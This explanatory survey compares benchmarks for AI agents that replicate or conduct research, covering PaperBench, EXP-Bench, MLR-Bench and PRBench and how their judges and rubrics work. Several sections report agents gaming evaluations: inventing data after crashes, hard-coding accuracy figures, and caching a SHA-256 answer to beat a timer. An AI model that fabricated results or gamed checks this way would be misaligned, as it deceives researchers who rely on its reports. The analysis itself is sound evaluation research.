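OpenAI has used PaperBench to help assess its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework includes a category for AI self-improvement, in which a model reaches the "High" threshold if it is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, lists PaperBench as one of four tests in this category. The others cover changes to OpenAI's code, Kaggle competitions and problems that had held up OpenAI's research.

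The GPT-5.2 test used the ten papers, out of twenty, that need less than 10 GB of outside data, and the model could not browse the internet. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the best OpenAI model on the test at the time. OpenAI concluded from the four tests together that GPT-5.2 was below the threshold. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published a week later for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, also includes a ten-paper version of PaperBench and reaches the same conclusion about self-improvement.

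PaperBench suits this purpose reasonably well, because a model that could reliably replicate new research would be concerning. But an overall score is ambiguous evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold defined in terms of engineers, since much of the score can come from code that never runs.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

These PaperBench scores aren't comparable enough to show a trend. With BasicAgent, Gemini-3-Flash scored 19.3% in 2026, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% in 2025 with half as much time. Gemini may be worse at the task, but the judge had also changed from o3-mini to GPT-5.4, and the hardware was different. Nobody has graded both sets of submissions with the same judge, so we can't separate these explanations.

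*AgentTime* also used different conditions. It covered three papers, asked agents to work for between five minutes and 3.3 hours, and used GPT-6 Luna as the judge. On one of the two submissions that o3 had also graded, Luna's score was 5.6 points lower than o3's. That gap is more than half of AiScientist's lead over the simpler agents, but two submissions are too few to show whether Luna is generally stricter.

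OpenAI's ten-paper scores aren't comparable with any of these. They do allow comparisons between OpenAI's own models, provided that the set-up stays the same.

### Whether execution and results have improved too

Code scores have risen from 43.4% for o1 to about 74% for DeepCode and ReproAgent. It is much harder to tell whether agents have also become better at running experiments and matching results. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both report scores for each paper but don't break them down by leaf type. OpenAI compares only overall scores in its discussion of GPT-5.2.

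Better code alone could account for all the overall scores in the table above, without any progress on execution or results. If code carries 51% to 59% of the weight, ReproAgent's 73.7% for code would be worth between 38% and 43% on the full benchmark, even if none of its programs ran. That is more than any agent in the table scored with execution and results included.

Still, agents have probably improved at execution. In 2025 the average reproduction run lasted 5.5 minutes. In AgentTime, which used a much faster GPU, 6 of 19 runs were still going at the four-hour limit. Some of those programs may have been stuck or inefficient, but many agents are evidently submitting much longer experiments.

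On PaperBench's physics paper, where most rubric leaves are about execution, AiScientist scored 58.8% with GLM-5, while o1's best run in 2025 scored 28.9%. Only 6% of the leaves are about code, so they would have to carry at least 59% of the weight for AiScientist to have reached its score through code alone. This is possible, but it seems more likely that AiScientist earned a good share of its marks by running experiments.

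There is no similar evidence about results, since an overall score doesn't show how many Result Match leaves an agent passed. Developers could report that number with little extra work, because the rubric labels every leaf by type and the judge has already graded each one.

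## The judge: accuracy on single requirements and agreement with experts

PaperBench scores depend on thousands of small decisions by a language model, so it matters how often those decisions are right and whether the mistakes tend to raise or lower scores. Even if the judge graded every leaf correctly, experts might disagree with the scores because the rubric could contain the wrong requirements. Researchers have measured the judge's errors fairly well, but there is much less evidence on whether the rubrics contain the right requirements.

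### How SimpleJudge reaches a decision

Starace and colleagues call their judge SimpleJudge. When it has to rank a submission's files by relevance, it uses only their names and locations, so it could miss good code in a file with an unhelpful name.

The judge is prompted to describe what a correct solution would look like, compare the submission with that description, and then decide on a 0 or a 1. Another model, GPT-4o, extracts the mark from the judge's answer. Grading a submission takes about 50 million input tokens, or roughly 120,000 per leaf, partly because each leaf is graded in a separate call that includes the paper. SimpleJudge can't run code, unlike the judge that Falck and colleagues used to train their replication agent.

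### JudgeEval and the F1 scores

Starace and colleagues tested SimpleJudge by comparing its marks with their own on JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers that they graded by hand. Some of the replications started from scratch and others from the original authors' code, so they may not closely resemble a typical agent's work.

The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the leaves passed by the judge that the human grader also passed. Recall is the share of the leaves passed by the human that the judge also passed. Then

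F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect judge scores 1. The table gives averages over the papers.

| Model used as judge | Overall F1 | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
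| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge because it did about as well as o1 for less than a tenth of the price. They estimated the cost of a human expert at $1,200 per paper.

o3-mini was very good at grading results and much weaker at grading code. Its F1 of 0.94 on results is 89% of the way from random guessing to perfection, while its 0.72 on code is only about half of the way. This is probably because a Result Match leaf mostly involves comparing outputs with the paper, whereas a Code Development leaf requires the judge to work out what a program would do without running it. Starace and colleagues consider 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress. But by the estimate given earlier, code carries more than half of PaperBench's weight, so the judge was least accurate on the leaves that matter most to the score.

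### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The final score can be more reliable than the judge's grades on single leaves, where its F1 is 0.72, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose a rubric has 300 leaves of equal weight and the judge gets a random 17% of them wrong, which was o3-mini's overall error rate on JudgeEval. The resulting random variation in the final score would have a standard deviation of only about two percentage points, and an average over twenty papers would vary less. Unequal weights increase the variation, since a mistake on a heavy leaf counts for more.

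Averaging removes this scatter, but it doesn't necessarily leave the right score. Let s be the true score, m the share of satisfied leaves that the judge wrongly fails, and f the share of unsatisfied leaves that it wrongly passes. The expected score is

expected score = s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × f

If m and f are both 17%, an attempt that deserves 20% gets about 30% on average, because it has many more unsatisfied leaves that the judge could pass by mistake than satisfied ones it could fail. An attempt that deserves 40% gets about 43%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13, but the better attempt still scores higher.

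A judge whose mistakes depend on how the code looks is a bigger concern. If it passes wrong code more often when the code is tidy, well documented and full of the paper's terminology, an agent that writes in that style will gain marks over one that doesn't, and grading more leaves won't remove that advantage. The problem would be worse in training, because GRPO would reinforce whatever style the judge was passing by mistake.

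We can't tell from JudgeEval how large this effect is. o3-mini's overall precision and recall as a judge were both 0.83, so it shows no obvious general lean towards passing or failing. But Starace and colleagues report only F1 for each type of leaf, and they didn't compare plausible wrong code with obviously wrong code. The judge isn't lenient with everything, though. In the main experiment, it gave o3-mini with BasicAgent 5.1% on code, so it can't have wrongly passed more than about 5% of those submissions' code leaves by weight. If wrong passes are common, they must be concentrated in submissions with much more code that looks right.

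### Newer judges on agentic coding

The JudgeEval results come from models of early 2025. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing a model's output with one requirement. In the 843 items about agentic coding, the judge reads the record of everything the agent did (49,400 tokens on average) and decides whether the agent met a requirement about, for example, the requested outcome, the use of tools or the project's rules.

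The agents had met 83% of the coding requirements, so a judge that passed everything would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied requirements that the judge passes and the share of unsatisfied requirements that it fails. A judge that passed everything would score 50% on this measure.

GPT-5.4 was the best judge of agentic coding at 89.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 85.0%. Hired annotators and an internal group labelled the same items independently, and Peng and colleagues resolved the differences between the two sets to get the final labels. Against those labels, the hired annotators scored 94.8% and the internal group 86.2%, an average of 90.5%. GPT-5.4 was therefore about as accurate as the human annotators on average, even though the comparison somewhat favours the humans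 because the final labels were based on theirs.

This is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how well GPT-5.4 would grade PaperBench's code leaves. Most of RuVerBench's coding requirements concern what an agent did, which the judge can look up in the record, whereas PaperBench's judge has to decide whether a program implements a method correctly. Peng and colleagues also excluded about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or couldn't be checked from the available evidence.

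*SA-Bench* (2026) is closer to replication. Its judge, GPT-5.5, compares claims from a paper with the code of an attempted reproduction and gives each claim a mark of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In a random sample of 200 claims, human checkers agreed with about 87% of the marks. The disagreements were mainly over whether the code had an incomplete version of the core mechanism (0.5) or lacked it (0.25). But the checkers saw the judge's marks first, and they might have agreed less often if they had graded the claims from scratch.

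Peng and colleagues also examined the strongest judges' mistakes. One common mistake is to accept partial evidence as if the agent had met the whole requirement. The opposite mistake is to demand things the requirement doesn't mention. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, Claude was the strict one. Changing the judge can therefore raise or lower everyone's scores, which is one more reason not to compare PaperBench results from different judges.

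None of the simple remedies works reliably. Telling the judge to pass only explicit and complete evidence improved Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points on coding but made Kimi K2.6 worse by 9.2. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped, but nearly all the gain came within three to five votes, since voting can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. A panel of different models might do better, because only about a fifth of the mistakes by GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude on coding overlapped.

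### Grading several requirements at once

Combining leaves can reduce the expense of grading each one in a separate call. The pruned rubric described earlier gave nearly the same score at a tenth of the cost, but Starace and colleagues mention that the cheaper judge performed unsatisfactorily in other cases. They expect that better judges will be able to grade larger branches, which would also make rubrics easier to write.

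Peng and colleagues tested a related shortcut more broadly, putting several requirements into one call but keeping a separate verdict for each. This made little difference on research reports, but on agentic coding every model they tested got worse, often by more than ten points, once a call contained four or five requirements. I expect similar losses on replication attempts, which resemble the coding tasks more closely because the evidence is spread over many files.

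### Rubrics that models write

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still give a misleading score if the rubric requires the wrong things. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) measured this on 72 reports, 24 correct and 48 flawed. The judge passed from about 4% to about 96% of the correct reports, depending on what the rubric required. Changing the judge model usually moved that share by only a few percentage points. A rubric written by Claude Opus improved after Opus saw labelled examples and learned that advice on fixing a problem was optional. These weren't replication tasks, but a replication rubric could easily have the same flaw if it required a detail that doesn't affect the result.

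Writing rubrics by hand is slow, which is a strong reason to have models do it, although o1 was unreliable at this in 2025. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied model-written rubrics for paper reproduction in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* They turned rubrics into checklists, had two models write new ones under four set-ups, and compared the results with the reference rubrics in wording and in the scores they produced. With the best set-up, agreement in scores came close to the human baseline.

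Hong and colleagues found that the rubrics were still often too fine-grained, gave scores that were too high and adapted poorly to the paper's field. The first two faults could be connected. In a checklist where every item counts equally, unlike in a weighted tree, splitting one item into ten gives that part of the work ten times the credit. A model that listed eight details of the code and two results would make code worth 80% of the score, even though no one chose that weight.

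In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues write that rubrics written by different models tend to disagree, even when each model's own rubrics are consistent. They also warn that a bad enough rubric can make evaluation worse than using no rubric.

*AutoSOTA* describes a system that uses model-written rubrics to reproduce published methods and then try to improve on them. One of its eight agents reads the paper and recursively splits the goal into a tree of requirements, which gives the other agents feedback as they work. Success depends on whether the new method beats the published number, so a bad rubric would probably waste effort more than it would inflate the final result. In a benchmark that reports the rubric score itself, a bad rubric could inflate the result directly.

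A compromise is for a model to draft the rubrics and an expert to correct them, as in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark gives an agent a scientific paper and asks it to carry out a follow-up study that one of the paper's authors proposed. Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and rubrics for 15 such studies, and the scientists made 112 edits. For example, one draft asked whether a new method drew on a narrow specialist literature, and the scientist widened this to physics, chemistry and applied mathematics.

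### Whether the scores match experts' opinions

Lee and colleagues also gave each scientist three follow-ups to their own paper, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order and without the models' names. The scientists said whether each follow-up had achieved the goal, what its major weaknesses were, and how its quality and impact compared with the original paper. Lee and colleagues split the answers into individual criticisms, then checked whether the rubric addressed each one and, if so, whether the automated judge had reached the same verdict.

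| Question to the author | Criticisms | Addressed by the rubric | Judge agreed, where addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| How do its quality and impact compare? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all criticisms that the automated grading got right: 100% for the goal, 78% for major weaknesses and 48% for quality and impact. The rubrics were therefore reliable for checking whether the work met conditions the scientist had set in advance, but not for judging whether it was good science.

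In one disagreement, the judge gave a paper full credit on two related requirements, citing its detailed comparisons with other methods. The paper did contain those comparisons, but an author complained that it summarised earlier research without explaining how that research motivated the new method.

The study started from the experts' criticisms, so it shows how many of them the grading caught, but not how often the grading penalized work the experts would have accepted. It also didn't compare the overall scores with the experts' overall ratings. A rubric could catch most individual faults and still rank papers badly if it weighted the faults wrongly.

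The main results of *Into the Unknown* show that an agent can earn high partial credit without producing a single successful paper. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the requirements specific to each study and 98% of those on integrity, such as reporting numbers that match the logs. Yet none of its 15 papers met every requirement, so none succeeded by the scientists' own conditions. Neither did any of the 120 papers from the other eight agents.

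Under all-or-nothing scoring, however, a single wrong mark can fail a whole paper. If a rubric had 50 requirements and the judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each one, a perfect paper would pass only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues reduced this risk by grading everything four times and using the majority verdict.

They also compared two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by running each four times on 52 submissions. Claude gave the same rating every time for 95% of the requirements specific to a study, against 90% for GPT-6 Astra. But it gave the same overall grade every time for only 58% of submissions, against 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude's inconsistent ratings more often fell on requirements that decided the outcome. A judge's average accuracy on single requirements can therefore be a poor guide to how reliable its overall grades are.

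### Finished engineering and rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked experts for an overall verdict without using a rubric tree. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS and gave each one to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their answer.

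The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, some synthetic or assembled by hand, and then presented weak negative results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and the Codex agent, failed in much the same ways.

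Model reviewers did fairly well here. The agents had other models review their drafts throughout, and over dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. They also raised many of the problems that the authors later pointed out. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times, so this doesn't show that the models could recognise a good paper.

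The evidence covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred approach to the question. Nobody scored the work with a rubric, so we can't say what partial credit it would have earned. Open-ended research also differs from replication, where the paper supplies the question, the method and a result to compare against. Working code should count for more in a replication because much less of the task depends on choosing the right experiment.

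## EXP-Bench and MLR-Bench: experiments graded stage by stage

An agent that runs its own experiment instead of replicating one has to decide what to vary, what to hold constant and how to interpret the results. Two benchmarks from May 2025 grade these stages separately, so it is possible to compare how well agents do on each stage with how often they succeed at all of them.

### How EXP-Bench turns papers into experiments

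*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 461 tasks built from 51 papers presented at two large machine-learning conferences in 2024. The agent gets a research question, a short description of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has to plan the experiment, write the missing code, run it and answer the question.

One task concerns HEAL, a system in which vehicles share sensor data to detect objects. The agent has to test whether HEAL still detects objects well when the vehicles' positions are slightly wrong. To do this, the agent must add position errors of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres, measure detection accuracy at each level and draw a conclusion.

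Models did most of the task writing. They extracted questions from each paper and searched its code for the scripts that answered them. Kon and colleagues then ran those scripts on a clean system, compared the output with the paper, and had an agent turn the working scripts into a list of requirements. Once this process was running smoothly, the models cost about $60 per paper and people needed only about 20 minutes to check each one, whereas a PaperBench rubric took weeks.

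The drawback is that the requirements closely follow one particular program. The HEAL list has 14 steps, including offering a second type of noise as an option and periodically saving pictures of the detections. The agent's instructions mention both, so checking for them is fair. But an agent could leave out the pictures and still answer the question correctly.

### Stage scores and complete success

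The judge, o3-mini, first reads the agent's log for signs of cheating, such as opening the paper or using made-up data. It then gives three marks. The design mark is the share of the experiment's variables that the agent identified correctly, and the implementation mark is the share of the listed requirements that its code meets. The conclusion is marked correct or incorrect. Separately, a program runs the agent's code in a clean environment to check whether it works and produces the expected output. The program does not run code from attempts that failed the cheating check.

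The agents used two scaffolds, OpenHands and the IterativeAgent scaffold from PaperBench, and had 40 minutes per task. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | Right code that runs | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, OpenHands | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 16.0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 13.4 | 14.9 | 0.4 |
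| Amazon Nova Pro, OpenHands | 18.2 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenHands | 20.6 | 26.2 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, OpenHands | 6.8 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, IterativeAgent | 6.4 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, IterativeAgent | 0.1 | 10.0 | 18.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Kon and colleagues rank o3-mini first because it has the highest rate of complete success. But its 0.5% rate is two of the 420 tasks on which they ran its code, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.4% is one of 235. If the four stage scores counted equally, Claude would lead by 24.4% to 18.7%. The ranking by complete success therefore depends on one or two tasks. The average is more stable, but it mostly gives credit to experiments that failed at least one stage.

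The Nova Pro rows show that an execution score can mean little by itself. Estimating from the percentages, about 54 of Nova Pro's programs ran across the two scaffolds combined, but none implemented the experiment acceptably. A program that does very little has fewer ways to fail. Kon and colleagues note that even mock implementations can run successfully, so they recommend counting implementation and execution together.

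EXP-Bench also reports how the average score across all agents falls as conditions are added, using only attempts whose code the researchers had run. With just the cheating check, the average is 20.6%, though the paper doesn't explain exactly what this figure measures. The average drops to 3.7% when the design and conclusion must also be correct, to 0.4% when the implementation must also be correct, and to 0.2% when the code must also run.

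The drop from 3.7% to 0.4% means about nine in ten attempts with the right design and conclusion lacked a complete implementation. Some of those may have missed only a minor step. In others, the agent probably guessed the conclusion, which is easy when the question is whether a published method works well and the answer is yes. The last drop looks small only because few attempts were left by then. If Kon and colleagues had added the conditions in a different order, the largest drops might have come at other stages, so we can't tell from this sequence which stage is hardest.

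### What the average says about joint success

Suppose an experiment has four stages and an agent passes each one 30% of the time. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing all four is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%

An average stage score of 30% is almost no guide to how often an agent completes an experiment. The agent completes 30% of its attempts if the same 30% pass every stage, but none if every attempt fails at least one stage.

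It is tempting to compare this 0.8% with EXP-Bench's 0.5% and conclude that success at one stage makes success at another slightly less likely. But o3-mini's stage scores were between 15% and 21%, not 30%. Multiplying its actual scores gives

0.184 × 0.203 × 0.150 × 0.210 = 0.0012, or about 0.12%

The observed rate is about four times as high. The rate under independence should be even lower than 0.12%, because the design and implementation scores are average shares of items met. An agent that meets 20% of the items on average can meet all of them on at most 20% of tasks, and probably does so on far fewer.

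A joint rate above the product would imply that an attempt that passes one stage is more likely to pass the others. The obvious reason is that some tasks are easier at every stage. Multiplying stage scores would then underestimate how often agents complete experiments. However, the evidence for this dependence between stages is weak. At a rate of 0.12%, about half a success would be expected in 420 tasks, and two or more would occur by chance roughly 9% of the time. Nova Pro's results also suggest the opposite for implementation and execution. EXP-Bench shows clearly that complete success was rare, but it has too few successes to show how the four stages depend on each other.

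### What went wrong at each stage

Kon and colleagues had a model sort the agents' errors into types. Missing essential components made up 39.7% of implementation errors, and script or file errors made up 23.8% of execution errors. The types of execution error add up to 100% on their own, so the two percentages are shares of different totals and we can't use them to determine which problem was more common overall.

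The most common type of execution failure was a badly configured environment or set of dependencies, at 29.4%. Together with the script and file errors and another 11.9% for missing dependencies, this accounts for about 65% of execution failures. These are problems like an uninstalled package, a missing file or a model name that the software didn't recognise, and they are often much easier to fix than a bad experiment. But until someone fixes them, the agent has no results to draw a conclusion from.

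### MLR-Bench and the experiments that didn't happen

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives agents more freedom. Its 201 tasks are descriptions of workshops at machine-learning conferences, on topics such as building trust in language models. The agent must come up with an idea, write a proposal, run experiments and write a paper. Chen and colleagues tested ideas and proposals on all 201 tasks, but experiments, writing and the complete process on only ten.

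MLR-Bench uses rating scales rather than trees of requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each rate the work from 1 to 10 on several qualities, and their average is the final rating. The qualities depend on the stage. For example, the models rate an idea for novelty and feasibility, and an experiment for completeness and soundness.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carried out the experiments. In 8 of the 10 tasks, the results it reported came from synthetic or placeholder data. Chen and colleagues found in the logs that this often happened when a program crashed or a dependency was missing. The agent then generated plausible numbers instead of reporting the failure.

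The instructions explicitly prohibited fake data. They also required the agent to debug the script until it ran without errors, run every baseline, and produce figures, tables and a discussion of the findings. They didn't cover what to do if the experiment couldn't be run. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to prioritize output that looked complete. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by giving the agent an easy way to report failure.

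In a similar case from EXP-Bench, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet added code to its reproduction script for the HEAL task that wrote fixed accuracy figures into the results files. The cheating check caught it. Rerunning the script from scratch, as PaperBench does, would not have caught it by itself, because the script would have written the same numbers again.

### Why other scores stay high

In MLR-Bench, an invented experiment can score well on completeness. A complete experiment includes all the necessary baselines and ablations (tests that remove one part of a method), reports all the relevant results and describes the set-up. A table of made-up numbers can include all of those baselines and ablations. Judges record fabrication separately, as true or false, and the rubric doesn't require them to lower the completeness rating when they find it.

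In the writing stage, the model turns the results it is given into a paper, and the judges rate the paper's clarity, completeness and consistency with those results. A paper that accurately reports invented numbers can score well on all three. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure writing, since the model writing the paper may not have invented the numbers. It becomes a problem when someone adds the writing score to the others and treats the total as a measure of research.

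For complete papers, the judges also had the experimental code, and their rubric asked directly whether the results were real. The three models that planned and wrote these papers, with Claude Code running the experiments, got these average ratings:

| Model | Clarity | Novelty | Soundness | Significance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.65 | 6.90 | 3.80 | 5.05 | 3.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.40 | 6.75 | 3.35 | 4.55 | 3.75 |
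| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.75 | 7.10 | 4.05 | 5.50 | 4.70 |

The judges give the overall rating separately and are told that a single weakness can be enough to lower it. Claude's papers received an overall rating of 4.7, although their other four ratings averaged 6.1, just above the 6 that Chen and colleagues treat as good enough to accept.

The exact ratings deserve some caution because the two judges often disagreed. Gemini rated the soundness of o4-mini's papers 2.0 on average, while Claude rated it 5.6. Chen and colleagues also tested o4-mini with AI Scientist V2, another automated research system. It scored 4.25 overall, close to the 3.95 in the table, but Gemini preferred AI Scientist V2 by 2.8 points and Claude preferred the system in the table by 2.2. The overall scores are close because these opposite preferences mostly cancel out when averaged.

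When the judges were compared with ten experienced reviewers, their ratings differed from a reviewer's by about as much as two reviewers' ratings differed from each other. The judges had an advantage in detecting fabrication because they inspected the code, while the reviewers mostly read the paper. Reviewers still caught some invented results by noticing implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have been near 0.5.

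### How newer agents do

The agents in both studies are now outdated. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2026 on 36 research and engineering tasks, with three runs per task. The agent starts with a program that works but performs poorly, and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. An automatic checker scores the result from 0 to 1 against the starting program and an expert's solution.

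Li and colleagues also calculated three process scores from each run's records, without a judge. Solution Framing is higher when an agent finds a good approach early. Execution reflects how reliably the agent's changes produce a program that runs correctly, with a deduction for failed builds. Feedback Control depends on whether the agent keeps its best version and recovers from changes that make the program worse.

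| Model | Final score | Solution Framing | Execution | Feedback Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 |

All seven models scored at least 0.88 on Execution, so trouble getting code to run rarely held them back. We can't compare this directly with the 15% to 33% that the better EXP-Bench agents achieved, because Li and colleagues' agents started with a working program and had much more time. Reliable execution also doesn't guarantee a finished piece of research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish on PRBench, a benchmark of physics papers.

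GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal final scores, but their process scores show that they worked very differently. Gemini's first evaluated version achieved 84% of its eventual best score on average, and it went through only about 2.5 rounds of changes. GPT-5.5 started at 45% of its best and went through about ten rounds.

Process scores need the same care as stage scores. Gemini beat GPT-5.5 on Feedback Control mainly because it made fewer changes that could go wrong. When its changes made the program worse, it recovered less well than GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues suggest that process scores could help design training rewards, but they warn that a short run can score high on Feedback Control without showing any ability to recover. Rewarding that score directly could teach an agent to stop early.

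Automatic checking doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 classify each model's best solution on each task, 252 in all. It classified 16 as exploiting a weakness in the evaluation, half of them from GPT-5.5. After a manual check, only three of the 252 counted as truly novel. In a separate test of whether agents could reuse lessons from earlier tasks, Gemini had to speed up SHA-256, a standard method for computing a file's digital fingerprint. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it when the timer started, which raised its best score by 0.62 without speeding up the calculation. A trick like this can raise Solution Framing as well as the final score, because both depend on the same checker.

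## PRBench and PaperBenchX: what changes when results carry more weight

An agent can earn more than half of PaperBench's marks for code that never runs. An obvious remedy is to move weight from code to results. PRBench and PaperBenchX, both from 2026, do roughly that, but they also change what counts as evidence.

### PRBench: 60% of the score for the data

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 computational physics papers from fields such as plasma physics and quantum optics. For each paper, the agent has to write the simulation from scratch, run it and save the numbers behind the figures. Physicists at Peking University chose the papers and reproduced each one first, so the grader has working code and data to compare with.

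The score has four parts:

score = 0.60 × data + 0.30 × code + 0.05 × understanding + 0.05 × completeness

The data mark depends on how closely the agent's numbers match the physicists' numbers, and the code mark on whether the program follows the paper's procedure. The understanding mark depends on identifying the right formulas and methods, and the completeness mark on submitting all the required files with non-trivial content. Qiu and colleagues chose the weight of each mark directly, whereas in PaperBench the total weight on code results from hundreds of local weights.

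They tested six agents, generally with three runs per paper. Codex and OpenCode are the programs that run the models. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Understanding | Code | Data | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 78.0 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 92.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 72.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 90.0 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenCode | 61.9 | 22.0 | 11.4 | 80.6 | 20.6 |
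| DeepSeek V3.2, OpenCode | 63.2 | 19.3 | 8.9 | 84.2 | 18.5 |
| Minimax 2.7, OpenCode | 55.6 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 86.0 | 18.0 |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | 50.5 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 67.0 | 17.9 |

Even with these weights, much of the score comes from work that produced no correct data. DeepSeek earned 7.4 points for understanding and completeness, which together carry a tenth of the weight, and only 5.3 for data. An agent with no marks for data and full marks for everything else would score 40%, more than any agent in the table. Perfect code alone could earn more than that on PaperBench, so the heavier weight on results reduces the problem.

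On PaperBench in 2025, every model would have scored below 1% if only results had counted. PRBench also avoids this problem, because its data mark counts scale and trend as well as exact values, so an agent can earn partial credit. The data scores still separate the best agent from the worst by 12 points.

Qiu and colleagues also report an End-to-End Callback Rate, the share of tasks on which an agent scores above 0.9 on all four parts. It was 0% for every agent. The weights don't affect this rate, because each part has to clear the threshold on its own. This is very strict in principle, since a run with a perfect data score would fail if it scored 0.85 on understanding. But the data scores were so low that the strictness probably made little difference.

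Some of the failures show why results deserve a lot of weight. In one task, the agent left out a single step around a Fourier transform, which shifted a light pulse by 500 femtoseconds and left the relevant part of the output almost entirely zero. In another, a missing factor of *i* made every value in an array invalid. Qiu and colleagues describe the rest of that program as structurally correct, and a judge reading the source could easily have missed the error. But when data carries a heavy weight, a program with one wrong factor scores much like a program that is wrong throughout. The 30% weight for code reduces this problem a little.

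Weighting results heavily is fair only if the paper contains enough information to reproduce them. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, had a language model compare 8,921 requirements from PaperBench's rubrics with the text of the papers. The model judged that the papers fully specified only 45% of the requirements, and the most common gap was a missing hyperparameter, such as a learning rate. An agent could follow such a paper faithfully and still miss the result. PaperBench's addenda fill some of these gaps. Qiu and colleagues instead excluded papers that omit essential details and checked that each computation could finish within a few hours.

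### What agents gain by inventing results

The more weight a rubric gives to results, the more an agent gains by faking them successfully. Qiu and colleagues found invented data in several tasks, usually after a simulation had crashed or run too slowly. In one task, the agent was supposed to simulate a chain of interacting quantum particles, but its program skipped the main stage of the calculation. Although the instructions prohibited hard-coded outputs, its figure scripts drew decay curves using constants the agent had typed in.

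This agent gained almost nothing, because some of its numbers were wrong by orders of magnitude. It could have faked its results more convincingly by copying the numbers from the paper it was given. PRBench partly guards against this because its grader can inspect the code as well as the outputs, and looks for results that the program never computed. PaperBench's judge doesn't see the source code when it grades results. If PaperBench moved most of the weight to results without changing that, an undetected copied number would earn much more credit than it does now.

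### The clean replay in PaperBenchX

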